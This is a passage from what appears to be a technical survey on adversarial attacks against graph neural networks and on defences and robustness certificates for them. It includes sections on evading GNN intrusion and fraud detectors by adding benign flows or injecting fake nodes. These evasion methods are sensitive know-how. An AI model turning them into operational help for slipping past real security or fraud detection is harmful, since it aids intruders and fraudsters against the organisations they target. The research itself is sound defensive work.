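| Chameleon | 58.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 31.3 |

The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the non-adaptive one. With two edge changes on Cora, it fooled RobustGCN on 49.3% of targets, compared with 58.0% for the non-adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the non-adaptive changes instead, so a well-built adaptive attack shouldn't do worse. The search probably failed to find the best edges. RobustGCN adds random noise to its predictions, which may make the gradients less reliable.

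Knowing the defence also helps an attacker little against RobustGCN, whose score in Mujkanovic and colleagues' evasion tests fell only from 0.28 to 0.22, a much smaller drop than GNNGuard's. The benchmark comparison therefore gives almost no indication of how GNNGuard would fare against an attacker who knows its threshold.

ElasticGNN's results are more encouraging. The share of targets it lost to the adaptive attack was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than the GCN's on the citation graphs, and about 46 to 57 points lower on the two Wikipedia graphs. On Cora, however, five edge changes fooled it on half of the targets. The adaptive version of PR-BCD was hardly stronger than the ordinary one, so an attack built with Mujkanovic and colleagues' full method might do more damage.

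### What distrusting links costs

A defence that ignored all links would be immune to edge changes, but it would be an MLP. On Cora, that would lower accuracy by about 21 points, going by the clean results of Aslan and colleagues. The defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested avoided this loss, with clean accuracy of roughly 80% to 85% on Cora-ML, close to the GCN's. About a fifth of the links in that graph join papers of different classes, so a filter can remove some links without losing much useful information.

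Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the more accurate of these models on clean data also tended to be more robust. This is partly a result of how they measured robustness, because a model that starts further above the MLP has a larger area under its curve. They also tuned the defences to be more robust without losing clean accuracy, which ruled out settings that trade accuracy for robustness. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* warns that defences that remove harmful parts of a graph may also damage structure the GNN needs.

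GNNGuard removed every link in the heterophilous Chameleon graph, where linked pages often have different features. All the attacks in the benchmark then had a success rate of zero at every budget. This rate does not measure accuracy, because Ngo and colleagues picked their targets from the nodes that each model classified correctly before the attack.

Without links, a GNNGuard model can use only the page features, as an MLP does. In Aslan and colleagues' experiments on Chameleon, a GCN was still more accurate than an MLP after Metattack had changed a fifth of the edges. If GNNGuard's accuracy is close to the MLP's, the defence lowers accuracy more than that attack did. On Squirrel, the other Wikipedia graph, a single change still fooled GNNGuard on 31% of targets on average, compared with about 39% for the plain GCN.

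Low attack success rates against other defences are equally hard to interpret without clean accuracy. When one edge was changed after training, the average success rate against GRAND was 19% on the citation graphs and 3% on the Wikipedia graphs. Ngo and colleagues treat such low rates as a sign of effective defence in one part of their paper and as a sign of failure under heterophily in another. Either reading is possible, since a model may resist edge changes by detecting false links or by barely using links at all.

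A single edge change after training made RUNG misclassify less than 2% of targets on either Wikipedia graph. When the change came before training, the rate rose to between 12% and 14%. RUNG therefore still learns from edges, unlike an MLP, but its accuracy could still be well below a GCN's.

Similarity filters also create a new way to attack through node features. If an attacker changes a target's words until its similarity to a real neighbour falls below 0.1, GNNGuard deletes the real link. The attacker can also make a false neighbour's words more like the target's, so the false link passes the filter. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, only GCN-SVD's developers had discussed feature changes.

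## Mathematical guarantees against edge changes

A certificate proves that a single prediction is safe from any edge changes within a fixed budget. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because another attack may succeed, as the adaptive attacks on GNNGuard did.

If edges change only at test time, an MLP has a certificate for every node and every budget, with no calculation needed. The certificate covers wrong predictions as well as right ones. Because every prediction is certified, the MLP's certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both correct and certified, equals its ordinary accuracy. For a GNN, robustness has to be proved node by node.

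### Voting over thinned graphs

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the graph, deletes edges at random from each, classifies the node in every copy and takes the most common answer. A false edge can then affect only the copies that keep it.

Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the right class wins 90% of the copies of the clean graph. The attacker now adds r edges anywhere in the graph. All r of them disappear from a copy with probability 0.8^r. The copies without them follow the same distribution as copies of the clean graph, so the right class wins 90% of those. Even if it loses all the others, its share is at least

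0.9 · 0.8^r

This is 0.72 for one added edge, 0.58 for two and 0.46 for three. The right class therefore keeps its majority after any two additions, but the proof doesn't cover three.

Deletions are easier to withstand. If the attacker deletes r edges, the noise would have deleted the same edges from a fraction 0.8^r of the clean copies anyway, and those look just like copies of the attacked graph. At worst, all the wrong answers, which make up 10% of the clean copies, fall within that fraction. The right class then has a share of at least

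1 − 0.1 / 0.8^r

This is 0.52 for seven deletions and 0.40 for eight, so the same vote covers seven deletions but only two additions.

The proof for deletions is also useful when a graph may already contain false edges. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that deleting those edges would restore the clean graph. If the right class wins 90% of the copies of the observed graph, and an attacker added no more than seven edges, the smoothed model would have given the same answer on the clean graph. This assumes that the false edges did not affect the model's training.

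The protection comes from using fewer links. A paper with four links loses all of them in 41% of the copies. The proof can cover r added links only if 0.8^r, the chance that the noise deletes all of them, exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote covers only three. To cover 68 added links, the noise would have to delete 99% of all links. Each copy would keep about 54 of Cora's 5,429 citations, and the model would be close to an MLP.

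### Adding random edges as well

Bojchevski and colleagues use noise that deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and also adds each missing edge with probability p₊. The two rates have to differ because graphs are sparse. Flipping each entry of the adjacency matrix with probability 0.01 would give each paper in Cora-ML about 28 random edges, while the average paper has only six real ones.

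For an attacker who adds r_a edges and deletes r_d, the certificate works as follows.

1. The defender classifies the node in many noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence limit for the winning class's share. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and 99% confidence.
2. Only the r_a + r_d changed entries distinguish copies of the clean graph from copies of the attacked one. The defender groups the copies by q, the number of these entries that differ from the clean graph.
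3. Each copy in group q is more likely to come from the clean graph than from the attacked one by the factor

   η_q = [p₊ / (1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) · [p₋ / (1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a)

4. The defender assumes the worst, namely that the right answers fall in the groups with the largest η_q, which are relatively rare among attacked copies. If the right class still wins more than half of the attacked copies, the prediction has a certificate.

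There are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph, so the calculation is fast. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, most of it spent classifying the copies. The method works for any GNN because it uses only the model's predictions. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original GNN, which may be less robust.

Robustness to added edges remains hard to prove. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues set p₋ to 0.4 and p₊ to 0.00002 for edges. If an attacker adds one edge, 60% of the attacked copies contain it, but only 20 in a million clean copies do. If the model was wrong on 17 of those 20, it could be wrong on 51% of the attacked copies. At these rates, the model must therefore classify all but about 16 in a million clean copies correctly before the proof covers a single added edge.

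### How many changes the proofs cover

Bojchevski and colleagues found that edge additions were the hardest changes to certify, and suggest this is because most nodes have few links. Word changes were easier to certify. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01 for the words, a GCN's predictions provably withstood the removal of 10.0 words or the addition of 3.4, on average. With a single rate of 0.1 for both, the average was 2.0.

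The models' ranking depended on what the attacker could change. GAT had the best certificates against word changes, while APPNP had the best against edge changes. APPNP had also held up comparatively well under Metattack. Even so, Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially to edge changes.

Later work measures certified robustness to edge changes. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) defines a certification ratio, the share of predictions that are certifiably correct for a given number of edge additions and deletions. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) reports accumulated certificates, which add up these ratios over the possible numbers of additions and deletions. For additions alone, the total is the average number of added edges that a prediction provably withstands, with wrong predictions counted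 as zero.

| Graph | Smoothed model | Accuracy (%) | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 82.3 | 0.21 | 4.41 |
| Cora-ML | Soft-Median-GDC | 83.3 | 0.66 | 4.90 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 71.0 | 0.11 | 3.88 |
| Citeseer | Soft-Median-GDC | 72.8 | 0.57 | 4.31 |

An average of 0.21 means that predictions were both correct and certified against even one added edge for at most 21% of the Cora-ML papers. Soft-Median-GDC tripled the average. It had also done best under Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive test-time attacks on the whole graph.

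### Exact verification

Smoothing can fail to certify a prediction that is robust. Exact verification either proves that no harmful change exists within the budget or finds one. The usual approach represents each edge the attacker may change as a variable that is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. It encodes the GNN's layers as constraints and uses a general-purpose solver to search for a graph within the budget on which the GNN predicts a different class. If no such graph exists, the prediction is robust.

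This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) replaced the general solver with a search built around the structure of a GNN. Their tool, RobLight, marks each edge as present, absent or undecided and repeats two quick checks.

- It runs the GNN on the graph closest to the original that fits the decisions so far. If the prediction changes, it has found an attack.
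- It calculates upper and lower limits for every class score over all the ways to settle the undecided edges. If no other class can win, that part of the search is finished.

The two checks form a partial solver, which runs in polynomial time but may not reach a decision. If neither check gives an answer, RobLight picks an undecided edge and examines both possibilities. This full search always reaches a decision, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided edges.

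Suppose a target's score is its own score of −1 plus its neighbours' scores of +2, +1 and +0.5, and a positive total gives the right class. The attacker may delete one link. With all three links undecided, the total could be anywhere from −1 to +2.5, so these limits don't show whether the prediction is robust. RobLight then checks both options for the link to the neighbour at +2. If the attacker deletes it, no more deletions are allowed and the total is +0.5. If the link stays, the total is at least +1, even if both other links are deleted. The total is positive in both cases, so the prediction is robust, and RobLight doesn't need to check the other deletions one by one.

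RobLight also stores intermediate results and starts with edges near the target. On Cora cases that every version of the tool could solve, its optimisations together cut the average time for a GNN with sum aggregation from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

Lu and colleagues tested four-layer GNNs that combine neighbours by a sum, a maximum or a mean and, like GraphSAGE, give a node's own features separate weights. The node-classification tests used directed graphs and allowed only edge deletions, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. With sum aggregation, Cora gave 10,832 combinations of paper and budget. RobLight settled 10,826 of them, in 0.22 seconds on average. GNNev, an earlier exact tool built on a general solver, settled 8,122 within the 300-second limit, averaging 23 seconds each.

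The table shows the percentage of nodes for which RobLight proved that the prediction of the GNN with sum aggregation was robust. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are small, heterophilous networks of web pages.

| Graph | 1 deletion | 2 deletions | 5 deletions | 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.5 | 65.6 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Citeseer | 84.3 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 72.3 |
| Cornell | 60.1 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
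| Texas | 57.9 | 41.0 | 34.4 | 33.3 |
| Wisconsin | 75.3 | 66.1 | 59.4 | 56.2 |

The percentages level off because many predictions withstand any number of deletions. On Cora, this is true for 1,447 of the 2,708 papers, while a single deletion changes the prediction for 580. Some of this robustness may come from the sparse data rather than the GNN, since the average Cora paper has only two incoming links and deletions can't affect a paper that has none. The figures also include wrong predictions and the nodes used for training.

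Lu and colleagues also allowed additions when they classified whole graphs, with budgets of up to five changes. On MUTAG, a collection of 188 chemical compounds, the GNN with sum aggregation was robust in only 58 of 1,128 combinations of compound and budget. Bojchevski and colleagues had certified a high share of the same compounds for a smoothed GIN, which also sums over neighbours. A certificate for a smoothed model doesn't carry over to an ordinary one, and these two models also differ in training and design. It is also unclear how many of the changed predictions are errors, since adding or removing a bond produces a different compound.

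Exact verification is still limited to small models. Lu and colleagues knew of no tool with exact results for GNNs with more than four layers or more than 32 numbers per node in each hidden layer. RobLight also doesn't handle simultaneous changes to edges and features.

### When the attacker changes the training graph

A test-time certificate assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't cover poisoning. The 2024 certificates of Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues account for an attack's effect on training, but they cover changes to features, not edges. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, from 2026, addresses changes to the training labels and the edges.

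Smoothing can in principle cover edge poisoning too, because its proof holds for any procedure that turns a graph into a prediction, including one that trains a model along the way. The defender would make many thinned copies of the graph, train a separate model on each and take a majority vote. If 900 of 1,000 models chose the right class, the lower confidence limit would be about 0.88, and after two added edges the share would still be at least 0.88 · 0.64 = 0.56. A thousand training runs are feasible for a small GCN. But two edges are very few compared with the more than 250 changes that Metattack could make on Cora with a 5% budget.

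### The gap between proofs and attacks

Attacks on an ordinary GCN succeed with not many more edge changes than the proofs cover. Günnemann reports that Nettack could change almost any node's prediction on Cora-ML when allowed as many edge changes as the node had links, so few predictions can be certified against that many changes. The uncertain cases mostly involve fewer changes.

Even with a single edge change, many more predictions withstand attack than can be certified. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 32% of correctly classified Cora targets by changing one edge after training, so 68% withstood the attack. The smoothing results allow certificates against one added edge for at most 26% of correctly classified Cora-ML papers. If the two tests were directly comparable, about 42% of correct predictions would have neither a known attack nor a proof. The comparison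 is only rough, because the tests use different versions of Cora and the certificates apply to a smoothed GCN.

A computer could close this gap for single edge changes by adding or removing the edge between each of Cora's 3.7 million pairs of papers, one at a time, and recording every prediction that changes. Testing several changes together requires a method like RobLight's search, extended to cover added edges.

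An MLP doesn't use edges, so its certified accuracy on Cora equals its clean accuracy, which Kipf and Welling and Aslan and colleagues measured at 55% to 63%. The smoothed GCN is far more accurate on the clean graph, but its certified accuracy against one added edge is at most 21%. The MLP is therefore the better of the two for someone who needs a guarantee for each individual paper. The smoothed Soft-Median-GDC might match it, since its average of 0.66 certified additions allows a certified accuracy of up to 66%.

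That comparison assumes the attacker can choose a different edge for every paper. Adding a single edge to the graph significantly affects only about ten papers in a two-layer GCN. Certificates calculated separately for each node don't account for this, so they can greatly underestimate how much accuracy a GNN keeps when all its predictions face the same attack.

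## Intrusion and fraud detection, where attackers have limited means

Most of the attacks described so far could add or remove any edge. Someone who breaks into a company network or files false insurance claims has much less control over the data and usually can't see the detector's predictions. Studies of intrusion and fraud detection test whether edge attacks still work under these limits.

### Turning network traffic into a graph

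Network equipment summarises traffic as flow records. Each record lists the two endpoints of a communication and features such as its duration and its number of bytes and packets. E-GraphSAGE, a GNN for intrusion detection, builds a flow graph from these records. Each node is an endpoint (an IP address and port number), and each edge is a flow with its features. The model classifies each edge as benign or malicious. Other detectors use a line graph, which has one node per flow and links two nodes if their flows share an endpoint.

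Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out which changes to such a graph an intruder can make. The intruder already controls at least one machine in the network and can add an edge by opening a connection from it, since one packet is enough to create a flow record. Deleting an edge would require access to the systems that record the flows or build the graph, which are among the best-protected parts of a network. The intruder could reduce the amount of malicious traffic, for example by using malware with a shorter list of DNS names, but that limits what the intrusion can achieve. Adding a flow from a machine the intruder doesn't control requires a forged source address, which common anti-spoofing measures prevent.

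This leaves three practical attacks, all at test time:

- **Benign flows:** each compromised endpoint opens harmless connections to random endpoints in the network.
- **Malicious flows:** each compromised endpoint sends additional malicious traffic to random endpoints.
- **New nodes:** compromised endpoints exchange harmless traffic with addresses or ports that were not in the graph.

The intruder needs to know some addresses in the network but not the detector's weights, and doesn't optimise the choice of edges.

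### Feature attacks and edge attacks on the same detectors

Venturi and colleagues tested E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE, a GraphSAGE model that runs on the line graph. They used CTU-13, which contains botnet traffic, and ToN-IoT, which contains several kinds of attack on connected devices. They trained each detector to recognise one threat. On clean data, E-GraphSAGE caught an average of 93% of malicious flows on CTU-13 and 97% on ToN-IoT, and LineGraphSAGE caught 92% and 98%.

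They also trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the same data and attacked all three models. The attack increased one or more of four flow features (duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and number of packets) by fixed amounts between 1 and 1,024. An intruder can do this by adding delays, junk data or junk packets. At the largest increase, the random forest's average detection rate on CTU-13 fell to about 10%, while the rates of both GNNs fell only slightly. On ToN-IoT, the random forest's detection rate fell less and the GNNs' rates did not fall.

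These results don't show that the links protected the GNNs. The feature attack came from earlier work on evading random forests, so it may work better against them than against GNNs. Decision trees also respond more abruptly than neural networks when a feature crosses a threshold. An MLP trained on the same flows would have helped separate the effect of the graph from that of the neural network. Venturi and colleagues also cite an attack in which feature changes chosen using a surrogate GNN cut another GNN detector's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) from 0.85 to 0.5.

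Edge attacks had the opposite effect. Adding one benign flow from each compromised endpoint made E-GraphSAGE miss most malicious flows in CTU-13. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but its detection rate fell below 50% in most CTU-13 cases once each endpoint had sent more than five such flows. Venturi and colleagues did not run these attacks on the random forest, but the attacks would not affect it if it uses only each flow's own features.

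On CTU-13, an intruder could evade the random forest by padding malicious flows, or evade E-GraphSAGE by adding harmless ones. Neither method requires access to the detector. Which model is safer depends partly on which change is easier to make without disrupting the intrusion or attracting attention, and the experiments did not measure that.

### Why one harmless connection can be enough

Even one added flow per endpoint can amount to a lot of traffic, because E-GraphSAGE treats every port on a machine as a separate endpoint. The test data for the Neris botnet contain 13,755 compromised endpoints, so the weakest version of the attack adds that many flows, equal to about 3% of the existing edges. This is similar to the budgets in many attacks on whole citation graphs.

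The new flows also reach the endpoints where they do the most damage to detection. The Menti botnet's test data contain 204 malicious flows and 201 compromised endpoints, or about one malicious flow per endpoint. If a model scored malicious flows +1 and benign flows −1 and averaged the scores at each endpoint, adding one benign flow to an endpoint with a single malicious flow would lower its average from +1 to 0.

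The denial-of-service (DoS) traffic in ToN-IoT has about 23 malicious flows per compromised endpoint. If malicious flows count as +1 and benign flows as −1, adding one benign flow lowers an endpoint's average only to +0.92, and adding 20 still leaves it at +0.07. This may explain why the DoS detectors withstood the benign-flow attack at every strength tested. Venturi and colleagues instead suggest that the attacker has little influence because this data set has only 202 compromised endpoints, but Menti has almost the same number and its E-GraphSAGE detector failed.

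LineGraphSAGE may have done better because it makes each flow a node. GraphSAGE has separate weights for a node's own features, which help keep the flow's features from being diluted by those of neighboring flows. E-GraphSAGE instead classifies a flow from the vectors of its two endpoints, which also reflect other flows at those endpoints.

### When more malicious traffic helps the detector

Adding malicious flows usually reduced E-GraphSAGE's detection rate more slowly than adding benign ones, although the rate still approached zero in most cases. For the Neris and Menti botnets and three threats in ToN-IoT, detection improved again as the number of added flows approached 20 per endpoint. Venturi and colleagues conclude that so much malicious traffic creates patterns that the detector recognises. Detection of distributed denial-of-service traffic hardly changed, perhaps because such attacks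 already consist of many malicious flows from the same endpoints.

Adding nodes seemed to be the weakest attack. One new node had little effect on E-GraphSAGE, and detection fell sharply mainly when attackers added at least 100 nodes that each received five or more flows. With 1,000 new nodes and 20 flows each, detection fell almost to zero for nearly every threat.

But the attacks used very different numbers of flows. Adding one new node with one flow creates a single edge in total, while the weakest benign-flow attack adds one flow for every compromised endpoint. For Neris, that is 13,755 flows, fairly close to the 20,000 in the strongest new-node attack. A fair ranking would give each attack the same number of flows.

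### Training the detector on misplaced flows

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, by Venturi, Stabili, Marchetti and others, repeats the three attacks on E-GraphSAGE and tests a defence. Without the defence, the detectors again did worst in nearly every case when benign flows were added, and detection often recovered as more malicious flows were added.

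The defence is a simple form of adversarial training:

1. Train the detector on the clean graph for 100 rounds.
2. Copy some benign flows and keep their features, but replace both endpoints with endpoints that have very few connections.
3. Add the copies to the training data and continue for another 100 rounds, increasing their number every 20 rounds.

The detector thus learns from harmless flows in unusual places, without anyone having to compute the most damaging edges.

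The largest improvement was for Menti. The undefended detector caught every malicious Menti flow in the clean test data but only 2.7% on average under the benign-flow attack. The additional training raised that average to 92.6%. Detectors for two other botnets, and for distributed denial of service and password attacks, also improved substantially, though none became perfect. The defence barely changed performance on clean data, where the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious flows caught, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT.

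The training examples closely resemble the attack that the defence handles best, since both consist of real benign flows with new endpoints. The attacker also chose destinations at random, so the tests don't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack. The robustness tests measured only how many malicious flows the detectors caught, not whether the attacks caused more false alarms.

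### Detectors that are hard to evade because they flag too much

*Are We There Yet?* (2025) attacks three detectors that combine a GNN with a recurrent network, which follows the graph over time. The detectors learn which connections are normal, score each new connection and flag those with low scores. The attacker can still only add connections, but now knows the model and chooses additions that make a malicious connection look normal. The attack succeeds only if the added connections also escape detection.

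The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against VGRNN, one of the detectors. The LANL data set comes from the internal network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and OpTC comes from a network of about 1,000 computers. The third data set combines real company traffic with simulated intrusions.

| Added edges | LANL | OpTC | Company traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 68 | 0 | 4 |
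| 5 | 100 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 | 75 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 88 | 4 |

VGRNN was a poor detector on the company data, although its results there look excellent. It flagged 6.5% to 24.3% of normal connections, depending on the intrusion, and at most about 5% of its alerts were correct. The connections that would have best hidden the intrusion triggered alerts themselves. A detector that flagged everything would be a constant classifier, which edge changes can't fool.

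The experiment also leaves out a useful comparison with older graph methods. PIKACHU, a detector based on random walks, did better than VGRNN on the company traffic, though partly because it used the true labels to set its threshold. The researchers did not attack PIKACHU because their method needs gradients that it doesn't provide. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PIKACHU is robust.

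Clean test results can also make detectors look more reliable than they are. Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025), in *REAL-IoT*, argue that researchers often train and test on a single data set, although traffic changes as devices, users and attack techniques change. They report that GNN detectors did worse in their tests, which included traffic from a physical network of small computers, than on standard benchmarks. A detector in use may therefore miss intrusions even if nobody tries to deceive it.

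### Fraud gangs that add their own nodes

Fraudsters often can't alter existing records, but they can create new accounts, reviews or claims. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, studied groups that use such additions to hide several fraudulent nodes at once. This is node injection. The attacker adds nodes V_in and edges E_in to make the detector misclassify as many of the gang's nodes as possible, subject to

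|V_in| ≤ Δ and |E_in| ≤ η

The attacker can only add edges that have at least one new node as an endpoint, so they can't delete edges or directly connect two existing nodes. But a new node can link to both, and a two-layer GNN then passes information from one to the other.

The attacker also chooses the new nodes' features, so an injected node can have a combination of extreme values that no existing node has. Injecting nodes, like changing edges, does not alter a feature-only model's test-time predictions for the existing nodes.

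Choi and colleagues' attack, MonTi, generates the features and links of all new nodes together. It plans them on a surrogate model, and it assumes that the gang can see the original graph and some of the labels. They tested it on three graphs:

- GossipCop-S, where news articles have links if several of the same users tweeted both;
- YelpChi, a graph of reviews;
- LifeIns, a graph of claims from an insurance company.

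The table gives the percentage of the gangs' nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack. The surrogate here was the same type of model as the detector. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are GNNs designed for fraud detection.

| Detector | News, before | News, after | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | Insurance, before | Insurance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.7 | 92.6 | 87.1 | 92.2 | 27.7 | 99.5 |
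| GraphSAGE | 26.0 | 97.1 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 13.7 | 61.0 |
| GAT | 11.3 | 94.3 | 35.1 | 93.3 | 16.8 | 100.0 |
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 90.2 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 16.4 | 26.8 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 | 90.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 | 16.2 | 20.6 |
| GAGA | 21.7 | 46.9 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 15.7 | 35.0 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors are more robust because they can handle links between fraudulent and honest nodes. The insurance results support this, but on the news graph CARE-GNN and PC-GNN still missed nine in ten targets. Some of the other figures overstate the detectors' robustness. On the review graph, CARE-GNN missed 55.6% of targets and PC-GNN missed 94.2% when MonTi used a GCN as its surrogate, far more than when the surrogate matched the detector. The matched attacks evidently failed to find the most damaging changes.

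With the GCN surrogate, GAGA remained the most robust of the three on the news graph, where it missed 41.3%, and on the review graph, where it missed 29.6%. Like label propagation, it uses the known labels of neighbours. Injected nodes have no known labels, which may limit their influence.

### How limited the gangs really are

The attacks on the news graph added an average of 52 articles and 2,356 links per gang to hide about 12 fake articles. On the insurance graph, they added about 19 claims and 130 links for gangs that averaged three to six claims. These are large additions for a group trying to stay unnoticed.

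Smaller attacks did less damage but still worked. When a gang and its direct neighbours total no more than ten nodes, Choi and colleagues' budget rule allows only one new article with at most nine links. With a GCN as the surrogate, these attacks raised the share of targets that CARE-GNN missed from 48.0% to 58.7%, and the share that GAGA missed from 16.4% to 28.0%. Among the gangs with the largest neighbourhoods, the share that GAGA missed rose from 28.7% to 56.1%. Choi and colleagues see this as a sign that large gangs are especially dangerous, but the larger gangs also received larger budgets.

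Producing the chosen features may also be difficult. An article's features are 768 numbers, and the gang would have to write a text that yields roughly the right ones. When Choi and colleagues copied the features of random existing articles instead, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of targets, compared with 89% under the full attack. GAGA missed 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack and 22% without any attack, so carefully chosen features matter much more against GAGA.

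MonTi's treatment of links is less realistic, because it lets the attacker choose them freely up to the budget, without the link costs that Wang and Gong used. On the news graph, two articles are connected only if several users tweet both, and the graph keeps mainly the strongest connections. In the insurance data, experts decided which relationships between claims count as links, so a fraudster can't simply pick a claim to connect to.

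The study shows that injected nodes can hide fraud from GNNs. It doesn't include a feature-only detector, so it doesn't show whether an insurer would catch more fraud under attack by ignoring the links.

### From experiments to systems in use

These studies attacked models on recorded or experimental data, not detectors in use at companies. Chen and colleagues' test on a rebuilt Pleiades came closer, but Pleiades is not a GNN. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* notes that the architectures that lead public rankings are seldom deployed. A company's detector may also work alongside fixed rules and human reviewers, who could catch what the GNN misses or notice thousands of odd connections.

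Public incident reports would be a poor measure of how often such attacks happen. A successful evasion raises no alert, and a company that later discovers the fraud may not know why its model missed it. The company may also not want to publish details that would help other attackers. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that GNNs in use are safe, although attacks that caused large, visible losses would be harder to keep secret.

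Even a confirmed case of missed fraud wouldn't show that the links were responsible. Fraudsters create fake accounts for many reasons, such as misleading customers or human reviewers. To find out, a company would need to keep the graph and the model as they were at the time, remove the suspicious links and rerun the model. If the model then classified the account as fraudulent, the links had caused it to miss the fraud, whether or not the fraudster knew the company used a GNN.
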